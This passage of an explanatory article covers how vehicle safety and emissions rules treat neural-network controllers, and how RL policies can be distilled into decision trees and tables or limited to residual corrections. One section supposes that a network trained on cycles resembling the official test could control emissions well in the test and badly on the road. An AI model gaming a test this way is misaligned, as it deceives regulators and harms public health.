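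Carmakers also sell vehicles in which neural networks recognise road signs, lanes and pedestrians, and ISO 26262 applies to this software too. Nobody knows how to write a good pedestrian detector by hand, so engineers accept the extra work of assuring a network. For an EGR valve or a gearbox, they already have a conventional controller that works and a familiar way of showing that it is safe, which helps to explain the caution about using networks for control. Under Salay and Czarnecki's gate, the team would have to use the conventional controller for every safety requirement that it can meet.

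Neural controllers lack an accepted route to compliance. A team seeking ASIL B for a lookup table can follow Part 6 of ISO 26262 and expect an assessor to recognise each piece of evidence. For a network, the team has to decide for itself what replaces inspection, how much testing is enough and how the result relates to an ASIL, and it may learn only at the end that the assessor disagrees. If the project has a fixed start of production, that risk can rule out a network almost as effectively as a ban would. However, a recognised method of assurance could remove the risk even if the network remained just as opaque.

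ISO standards are voluntary, not legal regulations, so departing from one does not by itself break the law. They gain force when a carmaker writes them into a supplier's contract, when a court uses them to judge whether engineering was careful, or when a legal rule refers to them. Type approval, the official certification that a vehicle type needs before sale, has separate rules.

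## What must a manufacturer explain to authorities and courts?

The EU, Japan and many other countries require type approval. The approval authority relies on a technical service, usually an independent test organisation, to examine the documents and test the car. Many of the technical rules come from WP.29, the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

A rule can require any of four kinds of explanation. Suppose a car with a neural steering assistant suddenly swerves. The manufacturer could describe what the assistant is for, what it measures and how far it may turn the wheels. It could provide tests showing that the assistant stays within those limits. It could provide recorded data showing what the sensors measured and what the assistant commanded just before the swerve. Finally, it could explain why the network issued that command. This last kind is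 the hardest to provide for a neural network, and the legal texts mostly require the other three.

### Steering and braking

UN Regulation 79, on steering, and Regulation 13-H, on passenger-car brakes, have similar annexes on electronic control systems. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) and the 2023 text of Regulation 13-H on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the manufacturer must provide "a simple explanation of all the control functions" and of how the system achieves its objectives. The manufacturer must also list every input with its working range and every output with the range over which the system can control it, and state the physical limits within which the system can maintain control.

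The manufacturer then describes its safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the system safe if something fails, such as switching to a backup. An analysis has to show how the system would react to each fault that affects safety.

For a neural steering assistant, the explanation might state that a trained network computes a steering torque from speed, lane position and steering angle, and that a separate program caps the torque. Judging from the wording of the annexes, this would probably be enough, because they treat each "unit" of a system as a single entity and require only an outline of its function. A network running on one ECU would be part of one unit, so its weights are a finer level of detail than the annexes examine.

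The clause on software applies most directly to the network. The manufacturer must explain the outline architecture and name its design methods and tools. For steering, it must also show evidence of how it arrived at the system's logic during development. For brakes, it only has to be prepared to show some evidence if the technical service requires it. With a neural network, this evidence would presumably be the training data or simulator, the reward function, the training runs and the validation results. These show how the weights were produced, but don't explain the purpose of any individual weight.

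The technical service audits the steering system's hazard analysis, its failure analysis, and the plans and results of its validation, which may include hardware-in-the-loop tests. The service itself selects some hazards and faults and judges whether the manufacturer's explanation of the safety concept is understandable and logical. It also tests some of the declared functions and simulates a failure in at least one unit.

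Some of the limits are simple to measure on a track, whatever computes the steering command. For example, when the car changes lanes automatically, the manoeuvre may add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the bend causes, and the driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force.

These annexes are still changing. WP.29 adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 79 in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In May, the UK proposed bringing the brake annex closer to the steering annex. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would require manufacturers to explain how their strategy keeps the brakes safe and to describe their validation plan. The technical service would have to assess both. Manufacturers would have to describe the brake system more fully, but they still would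 not have to explain individual network weights.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

UN Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Its introduction says that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). The regulation addresses system validation, monitoring in operation and information about the system, and includes an annex on auditing and a declaration of what the system can do (UNECE, 2024). A further series of amendments followed in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

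On 24 June 2026, WP.29 also adopted rules for systems that, at least under certain conditions, perform the whole driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises the main duties. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads. It must also monitor the system after sale and fit a device that stores driving data.

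The central document is a safety case, a form of assurance case. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

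The rules exist in two versions with different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for countries including the US and China, which each decide how to adopt it. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They too require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex, and manufacturers must report data from vehicles in use.

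Delegates had debated whether AI needed its own transparency rules. GlobalAutoRegs records that a Russian expert proposed treating AI as a design feature, with no design requirements, and using audits to deal with the risks. In September 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a French expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the need to check that AI systems work properly. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, later asked for transparency at type approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the rules adopted in 2026 as technology-neutral and performance-based, which puts them closer to the Russian proposal. A manufacturer can presumably build its safety case on tests and monitoring, without explaining the network's weights, if the assessor finds the argument convincing.

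A manufacturer needs new evidence after retraining a network. A UN working document on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that the manufacturer must validate and have assessed again before updating cars. The document also rules out networks that keep learning in customers' vehicles, at least in regulated safety systems.

### Emission strategies

Emissions approval examines the control function in more depth than the steering rules do, because of the Volkswagen scandal. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen diesels contained software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times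 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

EU law already prohibited such defeat devices. Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as an element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal driving. There are exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. However, car manufacturers did not have to describe their emission strategies in enough detail for an authority to find a hidden one until the Commission introduced that requirement in April 2016. It then became part of Regulation 2017/1151.

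Under the regulation, a base emission strategy is active throughout the engine's range of speed and load. An auxiliary emission strategy replaces or modifies it for a specific purpose and only while specific conditions last. For example, an engine might normally recirculate a lot of exhaust gas but recirculate less in severe cold to prevent deposits.

The manufacturer must describe these strategies in a confidential package of up to 100 pages, plus annexes. It must state the conditions and switch points, the software versions, and which auxiliary strategy takes priority when several are active. It must also state the purpose of each parameter that an auxiliary strategy uses, justify the strategy under one of the exceptions, and compare the risk with and without it.

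Volkswagen's software recirculated exhaust gas fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was a defeat device. A manufacturer can justify such a strategy only if it is strictly necessary to prevent immediate engine damage or an accident that would endanger people during normal use of the car. Even then, the strategy is unlawful if it would have to be active for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

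How this applies to a neural network has to be inferred. Picerno and colleagues' EGR network takes coolant temperature as one of its inputs, so it could learn in training to recirculate less gas when the engine is cold, even if no engineer decided that it should. No line of code would mark the start of an auxiliary strategy, and there might be no switch point to report, because the output could change gradually with temperature, speed and pedal position together.

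If the simulated drives in training resembled the official test too closely, the network could control emissions well in the test and badly elsewhere. A court might treat this as a defeat device even though nobody intended it, because the legal definition focuses on what the design does. But the definition also refers to sensing a parameter "for the purpose of" changing the controls, and a manufacturer could use that wording in its defence.

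The manufacturer could describe the network's behaviour by running it in many simulated situations. Each simulation would have to run until the valve settled, because the network commands the valve's speed rather than its position. Sixteen engine speeds, 16 pedal positions and 10 coolant temperatures give 2,560 combinations. Adding two more inputs with 10 values each gives 256,000. A computer could still manage that many, but eight of the network's 13 inputs would remain fixed.

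Such a survey could show where recirculation drops, but not why the drop is necessary. Earning the highest reward does not legally justify a strategy if the reward also counts soot, boost pressure and other engineering goals. The team would need separate evidence, for instance that normal recirculation at that temperature would destroy a component and endanger the driver.

A simpler solution would be to program every auxiliary strategy outside the network, with its own conditions and limits. Engineers could then document those strategies in the usual way. They would still have to show that the network had not learned another one.

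Euro 7, the newest set of EU emission rules, applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026. It keeps the ban on defeat devices, so the problem remains for new engines.

### Why the AI Act mostly does not apply

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. Providers must document these systems, design them to log events automatically, and make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output. A neural network that steers a car would count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval.

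Even so, these duties do not apply directly to the carmaker. The Act lists EU vehicle type-approval law in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2) only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems covered by that section. The most important of these for cars require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules on AI safety components. Transparency duties could therefore apply to vehicles later through those rules.

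The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, keeps this basic arrangement and leaves vehicles in Section B. It postpones the high-risk duties, until as late as August 2028 for AI in products.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it would not entitle a driver to an explanation of why a network moved a valve. Some AI in cars falls outside these special rules because it is not a safety component. A voice assistant, for example, may still have to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

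### What happens in court

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for injury and certain other damage caused by defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must have put it into national law by that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

Suppose a car with a neural EGR controller stalls at a junction and another vehicle hits it, injuring the driver. The driver normally has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and training records. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the cost and effort are proportionate, it can also require the carmaker to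 present the evidence in an easily understandable way, and a file of the network's weights would hardly meet that requirement.

The court presumes that the car was defective if the carmaker fails to disclose the evidence. It also presumes a defect if the driver shows that the car failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. A sudden stall might well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the driver would not need an explanation of the network.

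The court also presumes the defect, its link to the injury, or both if the driver shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. According to the recitals, claimants do not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that they face these difficulties.

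The carmaker can rebut each presumption. It might replay the log to show that the network commanded a safe valve position, then prove that a damaged fuel pump caused the stall. This defence needs recorded inputs and tests, but not an explanation of every command. If the network commanded an unsafe position, explaining why would not make the car less defective. The directive therefore does not require neural controllers to be explainable, but it shifts some of the burden created by their opacity from the injured person to the manufacturer.

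### The United States and China

The US has no type approval for vehicle safety. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not have to submit an explanation of the steering software first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests vehicles afterwards, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and offer a free remedy.

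For a neural controller, this probably means engineers face fewer questions before sale and harder ones after an accident. NHTSA can demand documents and data in an investigation, but it can establish a defect from dangerous behaviour alone. If the remedy is a retrained network, the manufacturer will need evidence that retraining fixed the fault without introducing a new one.

Emissions are an exception. The EPA certifies new vehicles before sale, and manufacturers must disclose their auxiliary emission control devices. The US definition of these devices is similar to the EU's definition of the sensing part of a defeat device. The EPA's case against Volkswagen included the company's failure to disclose its software. A neural engine controller would therefore raise a similar documentation problem in the US and the EU.

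US rules on automated driving may also move closer to those elsewhere. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start incorporating all or parts of the global regulation into national law, or to tell WP.29 why they cannot. The regulation has no direct force in the US until it is incorporated into US law.

China approves vehicles before sale and has begun to write its own mandatory rules. Its standard GB 44497-2024, in force since January 2026, requires automated driving systems to store data about their operation. In June 2026, the industry ministry announced more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, where a driver must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating conditions (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*,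 2026). The draft of these requirements was then complete and awaiting approval (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026). It includes standard test scenarios, which suggests that it emphasizes fixed tests more than the global regulation does.

The table compares what each set of rules requires from the manufacturer.

| Rules | Account of the function | Proof of behaviour | Recorded data | Reason for a single decision |
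|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN steering and brake annexes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Yes | Yes | Monitoring in use | No |
| UN automated driving rules | Yes, in the safety case | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU emissions approval | Yes, with reasons for auxiliary strategies | Yes | Diagnostic data | No |
| EU AI Act, for vehicle safety components | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly | No |
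| EU Product Liability Directive | If relevant to a court's disclosure order | Useful as a defence | If relevant to a court's disclosure order | No, but may help the defence |
| US vehicle safety law | Not before sale, but NHTSA can demand documents | Manufacturer certifies compliance | Some crash reports | Not routinely |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | No | Of the recorder | Yes | No |

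## Can a trained network be converted into a table engineers can check?

A manufacturer could easily list the switch points of an emission strategy if its engineers first turned the neural network into an ordinary table. They could do this by distillation, training a simpler model to imitate the network. Laflamme and colleagues distilled networks that choose gears for an automatic transmission and published one of the resulting tables, so anyone can check how readable it is and how much it increases fuel consumption.

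### From a network to a table

The first step is to train a network in the usual way. The team used a MathWorks car model in which a simulated driver works the pedals to follow a prescribed speed curve. For training, the curve was FTP-75, a US test cycle with a lot of accelerating and braking. Every half second, the network received the vehicle speed, the engine speed and the accelerator pedal position, and chose a gear. The reward was

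r = −α·|target speed − actual speed| − (fuel used since the last decision),

where α sets how much it matters to follow the curve. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of RL that keeps each change to the policy small. Different values of α and of the training settings produced many good networks, each with its own compromise between saving fuel and following the curve. The team took 34 of them further.

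The second step is to sample the network. The team used 100 values for each of the three inputs, which gives a million combinations, and recorded the gear the network output for each one. This requires no driving, because a program can feed any combination into the network.

In the third step, a standard program fits a decision tree to these samples. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold, and every path through it ends in a leaf that holds a gear. The program looks for the threshold that best separates the gears. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group of samples is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of samples with gear k. If half the samples are in third gear and half in eighth, the impurity is 0.5. A threshold that leaves nine-tenths third gear on one side and nine-tenths eighth gear on the other reduces the impurity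 of each side to 0.18. The program keeps splitting each side until the tree reaches a fixed depth, and each leaf takes the most common gear among its samples. A tree of depth 3 has at most three questions on any path, and at most seven questions and eight leaves in total.

Finally, every threshold in the tree becomes a grid line in a table, and each cell of the table takes its gear from the leaf that covers it. If input i has Nᵢ thresholds, the number of entries is

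S = (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × … × (N_M + 1)

for M inputs. The published example comes from a tree of depth 3 with two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The table always selects the same gear as the tree, so any loss of performance comes from the third step.

### What the 30 entries reveal

Many neighbouring entries are equal, and the whole table reduces to seven rules.

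| Vehicle speed (km/h) | Pedal | Engine speed (rpm) | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.45 | Any | Up to 2,091 | 2 |
| 20.45 to 39.54 | Any | Up to 2,091 | 6 |
| Up to 39.54 | Any | Above 2,091 | 3 |
| Above 39.54 | Up to half | Up to 3,667 | 8 |
| Above 39.54 | Up to half | Above 3,667 | 5 |
| Above 39.54 | Over half | Up to 3,485 | 6 |
| Above 39.54 | Over half | Above 3,485 | 4 |

Laflamme and colleagues noticed a fault in the fifth rule. When the car is moving fast, the engine is turning quickly and the pedal is no more than half down, the table selects fifth gear, although it selects eighth at every lower engine speed. The car shifted down in this way a few minutes into the simulated drive, while the original network and the conventional controller both stayed in eighth. The team attributes the fault to the tree's small depth. Their remedy is to change that one entry to 8 and test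 the table again, a local repair that a network does not allow.

An engineer would probably question other rules too. Below 39.54 km/h the pedal has no effect on gear choice, so a driver who presses it fully at 30 km/h gets the same gear as one who is cruising. The table never selects first gear, so the car pulls away in second. These rules caused no speed fault on FTP-75, so the test drive alone would not have exposed them.

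The table also shows one possible reason why the car shifts so often. Suppose the car is doing 20 km/h in second gear at 2,300 rpm. The table selects third, and the engine slows to, say, 1,500 rpm. At that engine speed the table selects second again, and the cycle can repeat. The conventional controller in the MathWorks model has the current gear as an input, so it can use different thresholds for shifting up and shifting down. The network and the table lack that input. Laflamme and colleagues give a more general reason, that neither the simulation nor the reward takes comfort into account. They also left out wear.

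The 3,545 rpm threshold, one of four for engine speed, is missing from the seven rules because the gears are the same above and below it. Without it, the table would need only 24 entries. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, merge such duplicate leaves automatically, which makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

The table does not show why 3,485 rpm is a better threshold than 3,300 rpm. That number came from a training run and a fitting program, just as the network's weights did. An engineer who has to state the purpose of each calibration value under ISO 26262 can see from the table what the value does, but must still find a reason for it.

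### What readability costs in fuel

The three controllers performed as follows on FTP-75.

| Controller | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table from the depth-3 tree | 40.88 | 0 |
| Conventional controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The network raised fuel economy over the conventional controller by 7.74 miles per gallon, or 20 per cent. The table raised it by 2.12 miles per gallon, or 5.5 per cent, so it kept about 27 per cent of the network's gain. Measured as fuel saved per mile, it kept 31 per cent.

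The faults make this comparison less clear-cut. A fault occurs when the car's speed stays outside a narrow band around the target for more than a second, and the test rules allow up to ten per cycle. The table had none, so it followed the target speed more closely than the network did, which may account for some of the fuel it used.

This is also a single example, which the team picked because it was the smallest tree to beat the conventional controller. They fitted trees of every depth from 1 to 20 to each of the 34 networks and compared each tree's fuel economy with its network's. The trees matched their networks reliably from a depth of about 9. Some shallower trees did as well or better by luck, but their results varied much more. The plot leaves out trees with more than ten faults, because a car that falls behind the speed curve can look economical.

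Nobody has yet shown that a carmaker could achieve the network's full 20 per cent fuel saving. All the tests were simulations, and the network saved fuel partly by shifting more often than drivers might accept. If limiting shifts for comfort removed much of that saving, the gap between the network and the table might narrow, or the table might lose its own saving too.

The team then tested the networks and trees on other standard driving cycles without further training. Trees of depth 3 used more fuel than their networks and were less consistent, whereas trees of depth 6 behaved much like their networks. The networks and trees both did worst on two cycles with a lot of high-speed driving, which FTP-75 hardly includes. One of the other cycles, the US city cycle UDDS, is itself part of FTP-75, so good results on it are weak evidence of performance in new conditions. Laflamme (2024), in *Explainability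 in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides on the same project, reports that the smallest tree to beat the conventional controller on both fuel and faults in every cycle had a depth of 5. Laflamme also reports that the table that the team first tried to train directly never beat the conventional controller.

### How quickly the tables grow

Increasing the depth from 3 to 5 adds only two questions to each path but can make the table about 40 times as large. The next table shows the largest possible sizes for three inputs, assuming every question uses a different threshold and the thresholds are spread as evenly as possible among the inputs.

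| Tree depth | Most questions | Most leaves | Most table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 36 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 1,452 |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 10,648 |
| 9 | 511 | 512 | 1,000,000 |

The last figure would be about five million, but 100 sampled values per input leave only 99 gaps in which a threshold can lie. Real trees will usually give smaller tables because they reuse thresholds and stop splitting where the gear is already clear. Even so, at the depth where trees reliably match their networks, the table could be so long that nobody would read all of it.

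The tree is far smaller than the table, because a threshold used in only one branch becomes a grid line across the whole table. An ECU could run the tree directly as a series of if-then statements. Engineers would lose the familiar table format but would have at most 512 leaves to review instead of up to a million entries.

How readable a decision tree is depends on what the reader wants to do. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separates the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. Anyone investigating a single bad shift has to follow at most nine comparisons in a tree of depth 9. A reviewer approving the tree for production has to read all of it, and a deep tree can be harder to read in full than a small network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies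 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes extracting the rules behind a deep tree's action, which is always possible, from doing the computation by hand, which people cannot do.

Adding inputs is a bigger problem than adding depth. Picerno and colleagues' valve network has 13 inputs, so even two thresholds per input would give a table of about 1.6 million entries. Sampling every combination of 100 values per input would take 10²⁶ evaluations of the network, which is too many to run. Laflamme and colleagues say that their uniform sampling works only because the gear-shift problem is so small, and that larger problems need another sampling method.

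### Choosing which states to sample

An alternative is to let the network drive and record the states it visits. This avoids impossible combinations, but the examples for the student, the simpler model that learns to imitate the network, then come only from driving that goes well. Once the student makes a mistake, it may enter a state that the network never reached and for which it has no example. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how such errors compound. If the student errs with probability ε in the states that the network visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give 0.1.

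Their remedy, called DAgger, has the student drive as well. The student first learns from a recording of the expert driving. The student then drives, and the program records what the expert would have done in each state the student reaches. The program adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new student on all of them, and repeats the process. This teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes. If the expert can recover quickly from those mistakes, the total error grows in proportion to T instead of T². The researchers tested the method on several tasks, including steering a car in a racing game.

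DAgger treats every state as equally important, but a wrong gear matters much more when a car is joining a motorway than when it is cruising. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which weights each state by the difference between the expected returns of its best and worst actions. In an invented example, the gears available while cruising have expected returns of 100, 99 and 98, so the weight is 2. When the car joins the motorway, the returns are 100, 95 and 40, so the weight is 60. The motorway state then appears 30 times as often as the cruising state in the data used to fit the tree, so more of the tree's questions help choose the right gear for joining the motorway.

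This made a large difference in the video game Pong, where the students received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while VIPER needed 769. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance. Across about 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat copying the expert's recorded drives.

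Uniform sampling, as in the gear-shift study, also covers the states that a student reaches by mistake. But it gives rare or impossible combinations as much weight as common ones. A shallow tree has few splits and may use some of them to separate gears in states that the car never enters. This may explain the unwanted fifth gear, since a leaf takes the most common gear among its grid points even if the car rarely visits most of them.

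Another way to save questions is to let the tree grow unevenly, since a fixed depth can lead to wasted questions like the 3,545 rpm threshold. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares full trees with trees that add questions only where they help. With 3 to 31 questions, the uneven trees generally came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size, if they had enough questions.

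### A close copy can be a bad controller

Tree-fitting programs maximise agreement with the network, but engineers care about how the vehicle behaves. Bastani and colleagues prove with a small example that a student (here, the tree) can agree far more with the expert (the network) than another student does and still perform much worse. The expert walks left along a row of squares and turns off at a particular square to collect a prize. One student always walks left, so it agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turning, but it misses the prize and gets nothing. Another student always walks right and disagrees with the expert at almost every step, but it reaches a second prize worth nearly as much.

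*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports a milder version of this in a simulated power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3 per cent of test states, yet it earned 23 per cent more reward than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes acted at random, while the tree always took the same action in the same state. They also trained the tree only on states in which at least one power line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so it specialised in difficult moments. But in one test the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit, which a good average reward does not show.

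High agreement gives little assurance either. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that coordinate simulated drones into decision trees, hoping to apply the trees' safety results to the networks. The trees and networks agreed 97.9 per cent of the time. In the worst case, where each disagreement could cause an accident, the upper bound on the increase in accident probability over 200 steps is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out. In simulation, the safety results for the trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but this was measured on only one task and is not a guarantee.

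A carmaker that installs the table can test it directly on the hardware-in-the-loop rig and in the car, so the network's test results no longer matter for approval. The carmaker must repeat the tests because distillation can introduce new faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified version of Pong into a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver, a program that searches for any case in which a stated rule fails, then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle it, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

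### Valves and other continuous commands

Decision trees suit gear selection because a gearbox has only a few gears. They suit valve control less well because a valve can open to any position, while each leaf of a tree holds one fixed command, so the command jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold. An ordinary map avoids such jumps by interpolating between its entries. The ECU could interpolate in a distilled table too, but the table would then behave differently from the tree that engineers had tested.

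*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project published in July, illustrates the effect on a pole balanced on a moving cart. The network could push the cart with any force between −3 and 3. The students distilled it into a tree of depth 7. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording so that the samples included recoveries from near-falls.

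They also gave the tree an extra input, which they call pole urgency:

urgency = angle + K × (rate of change of the angle).

With K = 0.2, for example, a pole that leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.5 radians per second has an urgency of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. It will soon lean to the left, and the controller should already be responding to that lean. A tree that compares one input at a time can only approximate this relationship with many small steps, but if the urgency is itself an input, the tree can test it with a single threshold. Engineers could do the same in a vehicle by first calculating a physically meaningful quantity and then using it as an axis of the table. Such inputs helped Farooq and Iqbal even more, raising agreement from 78.2 to 97.9 per cent, although their trees still had about 1,800 questions each.

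The pole stayed up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 tests. But the tree kept rapidly switching the direction of the force, so the pole swung between two positions. In an EGR valve, such switching could wear out the actuator. The students suggest smoothing the output with a filter, but a filter also delays the response, so engineers would have to test the combination again. The stability result is also doubtful. The students describe swings of about 0.5 radians to either side as safely within the failure limit of 0.209 radians, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

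Small trees lose much more performance on harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic distilled networks for ten simulated control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees came close to their networks, including one for a swimming robot. But the tree for a running robot scored 5,023 points against the network's 8,898, and the tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. Bastani and colleagues came much closer on a version of the running task, with 4,014 points against 4,189, but needed a tree of 9,757 nodes. Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with distilled policies nearly always matching the experts on simple control tasks but falling short on average for simulated robots.

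Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink their finished trees by removing the least-visited branches and checking the reward each time. For a simulated moon lander with continuous thrust, a tree cut from 1,024 leaves to 32 still earned 78 per cent of the network's reward. However, an intermediate version with 116 leaves earned only 52 per cent, and the results varied widely between landings. The method checks the reward because some rarely visited branches are essential. In a car, such a branch might handle cold starts at high altitude, and the reward check would protect it only if the test drives included such a start.

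## Can learning be limited to tuning an existing controller?

Engineers can keep the existing controller and train a network only to correct it. After training, they write the corrections into the controller's map and discard the network, so the finished car runs the same kind of software as before. Distillation, as in Laflamme and colleagues' gearbox study, instead starts with a network that has full control, and the simpler model that copies it performs somewhat worse.

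### A correction to a working controller

The training method is residual RL, which two robotics groups proposed at about the same time in 2018. The command in state s is

a(s) = π_H(s) + π_θ(s),

where π_H is the existing, hand-written controller and π_θ is the network's correction. Training changes only the network's weights, θ. If an air-mass map returns 511 milligrams and the network returns −14, the air-path controller receives a setpoint of 497.

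In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. Ordinary feedback control is good at moving an arm to a position, but friction and contact are hard to model. The hand-written controller succeeded in all 20 attempts when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were misaligned. With a learned correction added to the controller, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts with straight blocks and 15 of 20 with misaligned ones. Training on the real robot took under three hours.

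Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so the robot at first behaves exactly as it would under the existing controller. They also note that training does not need the existing controller's derivative. An outside team can therefore correct a car's ECU function without seeing its source code.

A small correction also makes training safer, since the random exploration stays close to behaviour that already works, but it limits what the network can improve. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes this trade-off in two earlier robotics projects. One let the learned policy change the existing controller's parameters, which weakened any safety guarantees the controller had. The other preserved the guarantees by allowing only a linear correction, which ruled out much of the possible improvement.

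In robotics, the network usually stays in the finished controller. *Residual MPC* (2025), for example, adds a learned correction to a model predictive controller for robot locomotion. A car with this kind of controller would still contain a network that somebody might have to explain.

### From the correction to a map

Kampmeier and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University remove the network at the end of a six-step process. In the setup step, engineers identify the function's inputs and outputs and find a way to feed a correction into the ECU. Carmakers rarely give outsiders full access, so the team searches the ECU's documentation for an unused correction map and repurposes it. The engineers also define the reward and choose driving cycles that cover every operating point of the function.

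The next two steps, generating experience and training the network on it, alternate many times. A validation run without random exploration follows every ten rounds. The engineers then select the network with the best validation result and, in the sixth step, transfer its corrections to the controller.

The transfer is simple for a map because the network and the map have the same two inputs, engine speed and injected fuel quantity. A program evaluates the network at each grid point and adds the result to the stored value. In the invented map from the air-mass example, suppose the network returns −20 and −12 at the two grid points with 20 milligrams of fuel, and −8 and −4 at the two with 24 milligrams. The entries change from 480, 520, 540 and 580 to 460, 508, 532 and 576. At 1,600 revolutions per minute and 21 milligrams of fuel, the setpoint falls from 511 to 496.8 milligrams.

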